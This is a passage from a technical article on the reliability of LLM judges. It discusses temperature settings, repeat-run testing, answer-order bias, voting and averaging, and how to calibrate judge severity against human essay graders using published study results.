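| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Thinking level |

Some services and tools ignore or change the temperature without returning an error, so a judge's configuration file can specify temperature 0 when the setting has no effect. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores a custom temperature for that model. OpenRouter, an intermediary, ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, although Anthropic's own service would reject the request. A grading tool from Letta labels temperature 0 "Deterministic" in its example configuration, but automatically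 changes it to 1.0 for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

The remaining controls do not replace temperature. Effort and thinking level affect how much a model reasons before it replies, but they don't make its choice of tokens repeatable. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests using the thinking level or a JSON schema to control "output determinism". A schema can guarantee that the grade is a whole number from 1 to 5, but not that it is the same each time.

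Fixing the effort level still makes sense, because the default can change between versions. On Claude Opus 5, requests that didn't specify the effort ran at "high". On Claude Opus 5.5, they run at "medium", according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. A developer who upgrades the judge from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the effort therefore changes both the model and the effort level.

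OpenAI's restriction also affects soft scores, because developers cannot request token probabilities with reasoning turned on. On GPT-6 Astra, they have to average repeated runs instead.

### The doubt that greedy decoding hides

Greedy decoding can also distort an average, because it hides how close a judge was to choosing another label. Suppose a judge gives "pass" a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 similar answers, and 60 of them deserve to pass. With greedy decoding, the judge passes all 100, so the reported pass rate is 100% instead of 60%.

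If the judge samples its label at temperature 1, it passes about 60 answers, so the pass rate is roughly right. But it often passes the wrong answers, and on average only 52 of its verdicts are correct (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). In this example, greedy decoding therefore gives more accurate individual verdicts, while sampling gives a more accurate pass rate. The soft score gives the right pass rate without the random errors from sampling. Real judges are seldom this well calibrated, however.

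Lowering the temperature also leaves biases in place. Feng and colleagues measured how often swapping the order of two answers changed Qwen3-30B's verdict. On easy pairs, the verdict changed 16.0% of the time at temperature 0.1 and 16.2% at 0.9. On hard pairs, the figures were 40.5% and 41.5%.

### When temperature 0 is the right choice

Temperature 0 is the best setting when a judge gives only a label and the developer can make only one call per answer. It returns the most probable label, which is the judge's best single estimate, while sampling would sometimes return a worse one. In the running example, sampling would return a label other than 4 in 65% of runs.

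Temperature 0 is also useful for testing changes to a judge. If a developer edits the rubric and reruns the same answers, fewer of the changed grades will be due to chance. It also helps the developer reproduce a disputed grade, although an exact match requires the same model version and, ideally, batch-invariant computation.

When a judge writes a rationale and the budget allows several calls, sampling at the default temperature and combining the verdicts is usually better than making a single call at temperature 0. The combined verdict draws on more than one line of reasoning, and the spread of the verdicts shows which answers are borderline. For judges without a temperature setting, combining verdicts from repeated calls is the only practical way to make the grades steadier.

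A developer who chooses temperature 0 should set it explicitly and check that it works. One simple test is to ask the judge 20 times for a random number between 1 and 1,000, with reasoning off if possible. At temperature 0, nearly all the replies should be the same. If they vary widely, the service is probably not applying the setting.

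## Running the judge again: how to measure repeatability and how many runs to use

Even at temperature 0, a judge may grade the same response differently when run again, so a developer who wants to know how often this happens has to rerun the judge and count the changes.

### Setting up a repeat test

A repeat test sends the same items to the same judge several times and keeps everything else fixed: the model version, prompt, answer order, output format, temperature or effort level, and parser. The items should be a random sample of the judge's ordinary work. Hand-picked borderline cases are also useful, but their results should be reported separately because they overstate how often grades change in normal use.

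About 200 items and three to five runs are enough for a first estimate. If two runs disagree on 10% of 200 items, the 95% interval is roughly 6% to 14%. Spreading the runs over several days helps, because the load on the provider's servers can affect the output.

Caching can make a judge look more repeatable than it is. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent repeated requests to judges through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to the provider. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical because the gateway was returning stored replies. Response identifiers in the logs revealed the problem.

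For labels, the most useful statistic is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Some studies instead report the share of items with any change, which grows with the number of runs. If a judge gives an item its usual label 90% of the time and one other label 10% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time. The chance of at least one change is also 18% with two runs, but 41% with five. For numerical grades, the equivalent statistic is the standard deviation of each item's grades across runs.

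### Keeping answer order out of the test

A judge can give the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt, yet change that verdict when the two answers swap positions. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured repeatability and sensitivity to answer order separately in recent models. Each judge compared 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, and judged about 500 of those pairs three times in each order. An answer counted as the winner only if it won in both orders.

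| Judge | Same verdict in all three runs | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (temperature 0) | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (temperature 0) | 94.2% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.7% | 78.5% |

Han and Kim set no temperature for the last three models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never changed a combined verdict, yet the order of the answers affected its verdict on 14.2% of pairs. If the order had varied at random from run to run, its verdicts would have seemed inconsistent.

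Running each item at least twice in each order shows how much of the disagreement comes from the order. If two runs in the same order disagree on 5% of items and two runs in different orders disagree on 17%, the order accounts for roughly 12 percentage points. The same method works for harmless changes to the prompt. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes a large version with 40 items, 48 prompts, both orders and four repeats, for a total of 15,360 calls, but a developer can learn a lot from two or three prompts.

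### Fifty runs per task

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare a pair of answers for each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1. A task's flip rate was the share of runs whose verdict (either answer or a tie) differed from the most common one.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
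| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Tasks with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0 (10 runs) | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The two judges' mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few tasks were close to it. Most were very stable, and 28% were very unstable. A rerun would change more verdicts than Yagubyan's estimate of about one in seven, because either run can be the unusual one. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of f, two runs disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). Averaged over the 29 tasks, this probability is about 18% for GPT-4o-mini, and slightly more if ties count as a third verdict.

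These figures describe a hard case because Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, which the judges gave average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Pairs with a clear winner would produce fewer flips. Both judges are also older models from one provider.

The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so the flip rates reflect both repeatability and sensitivity to order. This matters most at temperature 0, where Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in the provider's computation. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on an identical prompt but, on one task, picks whichever answer comes first. In ten runs with random order, the less common verdict would appear 3.8 times on average, a flip rate of 38%.

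At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini had flips on seven tasks, with an average flip rate of about 33%, which is close to what answer order alone would produce. Two such tasks would be enough to explain the 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini. Swapping closely matched answers changed verdicts so often in SAGE that seven order-sensitive tasks out of 29 would not be unusual. Answer order could therefore explain all the flips at temperature 0. A few runs with the order fixed would have shown whether it did.

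The paper also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 72% of tasks and treats this as a bias towards the first answer. But "A" refers to both the answer shown first and the one GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the judge may have preferred its own answers.

### How many votes a verdict needs

Yagubyan then took random subsets of the 50 runs and checked how often each subset's majority verdict matched the majority verdict of all 50. One run matched 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90%, and eleven runs 95%.

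A simple calculation suggests that voting should work much better. If each run independently matches the majority with probability p, and there are two possible verdicts, the majority of three runs matches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.86 this is 0.947, so three votes should almost reach 95%. The calculation assumes that every item is equally unstable. Suppose instead that 60% of items always get the same verdict and the other 40% match the majority with probability 0.65. The average for a single run is still 0.86, but extra votes help much less:

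| Votes | Every item at 0.86 | 60% at 1, 40% at 0.65 | Yagubyan's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 88.7% | about 90% |
| 11 | 99.8% | 94.1% | 95% |

Adding votes doesn't help with stable items and improves unstable ones only slowly. For the 15 tasks with flip rates of at least 10%, 15 votes were needed to reach 90%, and 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%.

For the closest tasks, even the majority verdict from 50 runs is unreliable. On two of them, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was 46%, so the leading verdict won by only 27 runs to 23, and another 50 runs could easily reverse the result. It makes more sense to record such an item as undecided than to keep running the judge until one verdict wins.

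Most items are stable, so running all of them eleven times wastes calls. A developer can run each item three times, stop if the verdicts agree, and otherwise continue to eleven runs. In the example with unequal items, this takes an average of 5.2 calls per item and matches the majority verdict 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.1% when every item is run eleven times.

### Why repeated greedy runs add little

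The voting formula requires independent runs. At temperature 0, a judge that writes a rationale mostly repeats the same one, so its runs tend to make the same error.

When the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of an average of k runs is

(error variance of one run) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

Ten runs remove 90% of the error variance when the runs are independent (ρ = 0), but only 9% when ρ = 0.9. Yagubyan recommends at least ten runs at temperature 0 as a minimum standard, but bases this on voting results from temperature 1, which don't apply at temperature 0. Repeated greedy runs are good for checking whether a server returns stable results, but runs used for averaging or voting should use the default temperature.

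### The reliability of an average grade

For numerical grades, the reliability of an average of k independent runs is

reliability = (item variance) / (item variance + error variance / k),

where item variance measures how much the items really differ in the judge's average grade, and error variance measures how much one item's grades differ from run to run. With an item variance of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2, the results are:

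| Runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Most of the gain in reliability comes from the first few runs. The number of runs needed for a target reliability R is R / (1 − R) times the error variance, divided by the item variance. With an error variance of 0.2 and an item variance of 0.8, a target of 0.95 requires 19 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 4.75 runs, which rounds up to five.

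Like the intraclass correlation, this number is lower when the answers are of similar quality. With an item variance of only 0.2, it would be 0.50 for one run and 0.80 for four. The answers in Yagubyan's study were very similar, which helps explain intraclass correlations of only 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The margin of error for a single grade is easier to apply to other answers than the correlation. It was about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale, because the standard deviation across repeats was about 0.6 points.

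*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be for a related statistic, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed. A reliability coefficient should therefore be reported with the spread of the grades.

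### When more items are better than more runs

Often the developer wants a system's average score, and the grades of individual answers don't matter. Anand gives a formula for the error variance of such an average when comparing systems on the same items with the same judges:

error variance = σ²_si / n_i + σ²_sj / n_j + σ²_sij / (n_i n_j) + σ²_e / (n_i n_j n_r).

Here n_i, n_j and n_r are the numbers of items, judges and runs. The first term arises because a system does better on some items than on others, and the second because some judges favour particular systems. The third covers combinations of these two effects, and the fourth is variation between runs. Running the judge more times reduces only the fourth term, while adding items reduces every term except the second.

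Suppose a developer has one judge and can make 200 calls per system. Suppose also that σ²_si and σ²_sij add up to 0.5 and σ²_e is 0.2. Leaving out the second term, grading 200 items once gives an error variance of 0.7 / 200 = 0.0035. Grading 50 items four times gives 0.5 / 50 + 0.2 / 200 = 0.011, about three times as much. When more items are available, it is better to grade each one once than to repeat runs on fewer items. A second run on some items is still worthwhile, because Anand's third and fourth terms can't be separated without repeats.

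Changes in verdicts between runs also partly cancel out in an average. On 100 tasks like Yagubyan's, GPT-4o-mini's win rate would have a run-to-run standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested the repeatability of average scores with ten runs of GPT-4o mini on 200 items per task. The 95% intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. When a judge is this consistent, the choice of judge may be a bigger source of error than variation between runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, in the applications studied, the choice of judge was the factor that most often accounted for much of the variance, while further repeats mattered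 much less.

### Repeats compared with rearranged prompts

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, compared ordinary repeats with harmless changes to the prompt. Judges read answers to 141 instructions and decided whether each of 653 requirements was met, partly met or not met. They did this five times at temperature 1 with the same prompt. At temperature 0, they also graded with three rearranged prompts, which changed the order of the requirements, their layout or the order of the sections. These are some of the results:

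| Judge | Any change in five runs | Two runs disagree | Label changes with a rearranged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 9.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 14.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 6.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4% | 18.1% | 10.5% |

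The last column compares two labels at a time, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. In that comparison, rearranging the prompt changed more labels than a rerun did in six of the eleven settings tested. Using the "any change" figure instead lowers that to three. So for several judges, a test with one fixed prompt misses at least half of the instability.

The comparison is still imperfect because the temperatures differ. There were no repeats at temperature 0, so some of the changes in the last column may also be ordinary variation between runs.

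Turning on reasoning improved macro-F1 for all four judges tested both ways, but three of them repeated their labels less often. Stability was also a poor guide to accuracy when the prompts were rearranged. When a new arrangement changed whether a label was correct, it made the label wrong in 42% to 64% of cases, depending on the judge. Neither the original nor the rearranged prompts were clearly better, so averaging over a few arrangements is more sensible than searching for the most stable one.

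### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A judge can return the same verdict every time but give different reasons for it. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models check 320 computer-written performance reviews and career statements against yes-or-no criteria. Each judge ran 90 times at temperature 0. Average agreement between runs was above 99% for every group of criteria.

The reasons were much less stable. Shergadwala grouped matching reasons and measured the share of runs in the largest group. For a criterion that limited reviews to 200 words, this share was only 19%, because the judges reported different word counts. A judge that counts 155 words in one run and 170 in the next passes the review both times, but at least one of the counts is wrong. On a review of 198 words, the same kind of error could change the verdict. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks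 to ordinary code, which counts correctly every time.

Varying reasons are less worrying for criteria such as whether a statement is "action-oriented", where the share was 35%. A statement may contain several good examples, so the judge can cite a different one in each run without making a mistake.

Choosing an agreement statistic can be hard when nearly every verdict is the same. On one criterion in the study, the runs agreed 99.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels, was only 0.523. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, was 0.996. Shergadwala calls the low kappa a statistical artifact and prefers AC1.

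A small example suggests that kappa is still useful. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers twice. It passes 997 both times, fails one both times, and changes its verdict on two. Agreement is 99.8%, AC1 is 0.998 and kappa is 0.50. Only one of the three answers that ever failed did so twice. If the judge is meant to catch rare failures, the low kappa is a better warning than the high agreement or AC1. Reporting how often each label repeats avoids having to choose between kappa and AC1. In this example, a fail was followed by another fail about half the time.

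### A tool for running these tests

The research organization RAND has released open-source software that automates many of these tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software takes a set of graded items and produces exact duplicates, paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, and copies with different spacing. It also writes versions that should get a different grade, and a person can review all of these before the judge grades them.

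They tried it with four judges on several benchmarks, using about ten items per test. With exact duplicates, the average score was 83% on FORTRESS and 68% on HarmBench, which both test responses to dangerous requests, and 38% on PERSUADE, a set of school essays graded from 1 to 6. These scores measure how often the judge's grade matches an expected label, not how often the judge repeats its own grade. A judge that gives an essay a 4 every time scores zero if the expected grade is 5.

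This also affects the paper's conclusion that judges are especially sensitive to layout. On the essays, the three spacing tests averaged 35%, 40% and 53%, but unchanged duplicates scored only 38%, so changing the layout did little or no measurable harm. On HarmBench, the spacing tests scored 50% to 62%, below the 68% for duplicates, though with so few items the difference could be due to chance. The harness is convenient for producing test items, but to measure repeatability, a developer should save the individual grades and compare them with one another.

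### Choosing the number of runs

For an average over hundreds of items, one run per item is usually enough, with a second run on about 200 of them to measure the variation between runs. For grades of individual answers, three to five runs on a pilot set provide the variances for the reliability formula. For individual verdicts, three runs per item is a reasonable start, with more for any item whose verdicts differ.

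If the verdict depends on the order of the two answers, half of the runs should use each order. Extra runs in a single order would only make the judge's preference for one position look more certain.

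## Checking the scores against people

A judge that misreads the rubric or always grades two points too low makes the same mistake on every run, so more runs can't expose it. A developer can find such mistakes only by comparing the judge's grades with grades from another source, which for open-ended work usually means people.

LLaMA-3-8B, the more repeatable of Tiwari's two small judges, was also further from the human grades. Its average error was 27.7 points out of 100, against 18.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Both gave scores that were too high, LLaMA by 23 points on average and Qwen by 9.5. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.531, so they must also have shared many mistakes. If their errors had been independent, the correlation would have been only about 0.09, the product of their correlations with the human grades (0.275 and 0.340).

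Much stronger models also agree with themselves more than with people. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, used 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics answers to an AI assistant from Khan Academy. Three trained people decided whether each student had met two or three criteria, and the majority verdict served as the reference. These are the kappas for four judges at temperature 1, with reasoning off or at its minimum:

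| Judge | Agreement with itself (three runs) | Agreement with people (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.886 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.908 | 0.756 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.942 | 0.701 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.965 | 0.713 |

The two judges whose scores were most consistent from run to run had the lowest agreement with people. Taking a majority vote over seven runs raised agreement with people by less than 0.02. Letting the judge reason raised it more in some cases. GPT-5.4's agreement rose from 0.701 to 0.760 at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 0.713 to 0.782 at medium effort.

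At temperature 0, agreement with people ranged from 0.564 to 0.714, with GPT-5.4 Nano the lowest. Its replies were short and it rarely changed its verdict at temperature 1, so greedy decoding should usually have returned the same verdict as sampling. Temperature alone therefore can't easily explain the drop from 0.750 to 0.564, and something else may have differed between those runs.

### What the comparison has to include

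With only one human grade per item, the developer can't tell the judge's mistakes from the rater's. Three raters per item is a workable minimum. They should grade independently, without seeing the judge's scores, and the developer should keep every individual grade as well as the average or majority.

A judge's agreement with people means little unless we know how well people agree with one another, which the individual grades show. Frohn's raters had kappas between 0.66 and 0.91 on the seven criteria, with an average of 0.78. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, seems to have matched them with 0.79, but the comparison favors the judge. Its score measures agreement with the majority of three people, which contains fewer mistakes than any one person's grades, while the raters' kappas measure agreement between individuals.

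We can roughly estimate how much this matters by assuming that both verdicts are equally common and that the raters make mistakes independently. A kappa of 0.78 between two people then implies that each is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of three about 1% of the time. A fourth person of the same skill would have a kappa of about 0.87 with that majority. By this estimate, Gemini's 0.79 is good but short of human performance. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring the judge and people against the same standard, for example by comparing the judge's agreement with rater B to rater A's agreement with rater B.

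The sample also needs enough borderline items to measure the judge's accuracy on them. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of easy items and 60% of borderline ones. If one item in ten is borderline, it will be right on about 94% of a random sample, despite its frequent errors on borderline items. A sample of 200 would contain only about 20 borderline items, and 12 correct verdicts out of 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 60 correct out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%.

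Answers whose verdicts change between runs, or whose soft scores lie near a cut-off, are good candidates for this extra group. The developer still needs a random sample, because a wrong verdict can also be stable between runs and have a soft score far from the cut-off. An overall figure should weight the two groups by how common they are in normal use.

Finally, the comparison has to measure the size of the errors as well as the correlation, because correlation ignores severity.

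### Twelve judges grading the same essays

The most detailed study of severity is *LLM Judges as Raters*, which Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli released in August 2026. Twelve judges from four providers graded 977 Portuguese essays, and eleven of them also graded 1,400 English ones. The Portuguese essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, whose five essay sub-scores add up to a total between 0 and 1,000. The English essays came from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had graded each essay independently.

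Every judge graded every essay three times at temperature 0.7, without writing a rationale. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. This makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction.

These are the results for six of the judges on the Portuguese essays. Severity is the judge's average difference from the human grade, and a negative number means that the judge was harsher. The typical error is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference:

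| Judge | Severity | Correlation with people | Typical error | Typical error without severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

The twelve judges ranged from 30 points too generous to 189 points too harsh, while their correlations all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone who chose the judge with the highest correlation would have picked Claude Opus 4.6, whose typical error was tied for the second largest.

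The last column follows from the relation

RMSE² = severity² + (remaining error)².

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of any judge, but the smallest after correction for severity. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest error after this correction, although its average score was close to the human average. The best choice of judge therefore depends on whether a developer can correct for severity.

The remaining errors are still large. The human grades had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human grade would produce a typical error of 180. No judge did much better than that. Some of the error comes from the human grades themselves. Each Portuguese essay had only one score, from a website that corrects practice essays, with no record of who graded it, so even a perfect judge would not match the scores exactly.

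The English essays provide a firmer benchmark. In each of the four sets, the two trained raters' averages differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the eleven judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven averages naturally span a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was 8 to 15 times as large. Every judge was harsher than the raters on all four sets. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the judges, because the raters had trained for the task and the judges had only a written guide.

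### Severity depends on the text and the rubric

A model's severity as a judge can vary with the essays, the rubric's wording and the scoring format, so a developer can't look up a fixed value for it. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, but it graded the English ones lower than people did, by an average of 19% of the range. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in almost the same order from lenient to harsh, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89. Rewording the English rubric changed the order more, with a correlation of 0.56. Replacing the five Portuguese sub-scores with a single overall score also changed some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human grades.

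Judges can flag too much in other fields as well. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), a study of hate speech, all nine language models were more likely than the median person to label comments as hateful. Models from the same provider sometimes differed widely.

Severity can also vary with essay quality. On average, the judges gave the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points more than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean. An essay can land in the top fifth because its human grader was too generous, and any independent grader will then tend to score it lower.

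To get around this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's grades and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth. Adding a constant to every grade will therefore work well for some kinds of text and badly for others.

### How much repeated runs could have helped

Variation between runs accounted for only 7.8% of all the variation in the Portuguese grades. Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 16.7%, and disagreements between judges about particular essays accounted for another 14.3%. Averaging ten runs would have removed nine tenths of the variation between runs, but it would not have reduced the variation from the other two sources.

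Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature setting. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0 removed all of the variation for one judge and at least 38% for the others. The judges stayed about as severe as before, with no judge's average score changing by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

### A finding about halo that reversed

Sunkavalli also tested whether judges show more halo than trained people. The test measured the correlation that remained between an essay's sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. This correlation averaged 0.264 for the judges on the Portuguese essays. The human baseline, from two of the English sets, was 0.148. The pre-registered rule required a gap of more than 0.10, and the gap was 0.116.

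This compared different essays, languages and sub-scores, and the baseline averaged two unlike groups of raters, one with almost no halo and one at about 0.26. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges give the same sub-scores to the same English essays as the people had. The result reversed:

| English set | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

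In both sets, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected person. Sunkavalli still treats the question as open, with good reason. The second analysis was not pre-registered and was done in response to criticism of a result already known. The human figures also rose sharply when people and judges were analysed together, so the measure is unstable.

In a test with six inexpensive judges, grading each sub-score in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. That doesn't prove the separate sub-scores were better, because random errors would also weaken the correlation between sub-scores.

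### New versions move the scores

A judge's severity can change when its provider releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays, and all five shifts were larger than chance could explain:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
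| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average score fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. The shifts went in both directions, even within one model family, so a developer can't predict the next shift from the last. Developers also can't always stay on an old version. Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study, so only eleven judges graded the English essays.

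Two of the pre-registered hypotheses failed. Agreement with people, measured with a weighted kappa, changed in four of the five pairs, whereas Sunkavalli had expected "silent drift", in which a new version changes how severely it scores but agrees with people as much as before.

The other failed hypothesis was that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with people. Some adjacent judges swapped places in the ranking by weighted kappa after the correction, but the largest swap involved a difference of only 0.029. Chance alone could produce differences of up to 0.107, so the test could have missed real differences smaller than that. The result also doesn't apply to rankings by typical error, where removing severity moves Claude Sonnet 4.6 from last place to first.

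### Calibrating a judge and watching for shifts

The simplest remedy is to have people grade a sample, calculate how far the judge's grades differ from theirs on average, and subtract that difference from every later grade. In simulations on the Portuguese essays, this lowered the judges' typical error on other essays from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-graded essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A straight-line correction, which can also rescale the grades, lowered it to 154 with 100 essays. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of grades did worse, at 178, because it overfitted the small sample.

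Calibration matters most where a score has to reach a pass mark. At a mark of 600, Nova Lite, the harshest of the inexpensive judges, gave these results as shares of all essays:

| | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Average difference removed | 10% | 16% | 26% |

The correction prevented most of the wrongful fails but also made the judges pass many more essays that people had failed. A quarter of the decisions were still wrong, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted. Results were similar on one English set, with a second trained rater as the reference. Without correction, the judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%, while the other trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

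A judge model needs to be calibrated again when its version changes. When Sunkavalli simulated calibrating Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 essays, the false decline of 133 points disappeared on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of the simulations.

Detecting a shift is easier than correcting it because detection needs no human grades. The developer grades a fixed set of essays with both versions and runs a paired t-test, which compares the average change with how much the change varies between essays. With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five shifts, but it was too weak to reliably detect the 19-point shift in Claude Opus. If the change has a standard deviation of 47 points across essays, the lowest in the study, the standard error with 20 essays is 47/√20 = 10.5 points, so the shift is less than two standard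 errors. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points, and the test will nearly always detect the shift.

A project needs to record the old version's scores before switching, since the old model may no longer be available afterwards. All the API calls for the study cost about $460, so most projects can afford similar checks.

These results come from essays on one hosting platform, and the providers have since released newer models. But newer versions' scores were not consistently closer to people's scores, so a developer can't assume that an upgrade has corrected a model's severity.

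### Where judges match people

On some tasks, judges agree with a human rater about as well as another person does. The clearest case in the essay study is the English set of long narrative essays. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, had a correlation of 0.69 with one trained rater, compared with 0.62 for the other trained rater. Its typical error was also slightly smaller than the difference between the two raters, at 2.63 points against 2.74. Qwen3-32B was the best of eleven judges, so luck may explain part of this result.

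On the other three English sets, even the best judge had a larger typical error than the second person would have. The gap was widest on set 7, with 3.54 points for the best judge and 1.88 for the second person. Part of the gap comes from the judges' severity, because nobody had calibrated them.

A judge can agree with a human rater more closely than two human raters agree with each other and still be imperfect. If two raters' scores have a correlation of r, and their errors are independent, the highest expected correlation between a judge's scores and those of one rater is √r. For the narrative essays, this limit is √0.62 = 0.79. The best judge therefore ranked these essays better than a single trained person would, but worse than the average of a large panel would.

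The comparison of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues covers a wider range of tasks, with about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench records human preferences, while the items in JudgeBench and RewardBench have a known right or better answer. These are some of the kappas:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
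| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |

The best judges nearly match the reference when one answer is clearly right or better. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct answer on 96% of JudgeBench items. It and the other reasoning models were run with their reasoning suppressed. The kappas on MT-Bench are much lower, probably in large part because they count ties.

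MT-Bench also can't distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa nearly doubled on JudgeBench but rose by only 0.006 on MT-Bench, probably because the human raters disagree with one another. Excluding ties, the 21 judges matched the human preference in 79% to 85% of cases, and people matched one another in 81% in the original 2023 study. Judges had already reached the human level of agreement, so a better judge could not score much higher.

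A judge's rank depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers, with a chance-corrected statistic, both answer orders and at least three runs. They also found that none of the 21 judges had more than a negligible preference for longer answers. The recommended tests can help a developer draw up a shortlist, but they can't replace human grades on the developer's own task because, as the essay results show, a judge's severity can change a lot with the rubric and the text.

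### When people disagree for good reason

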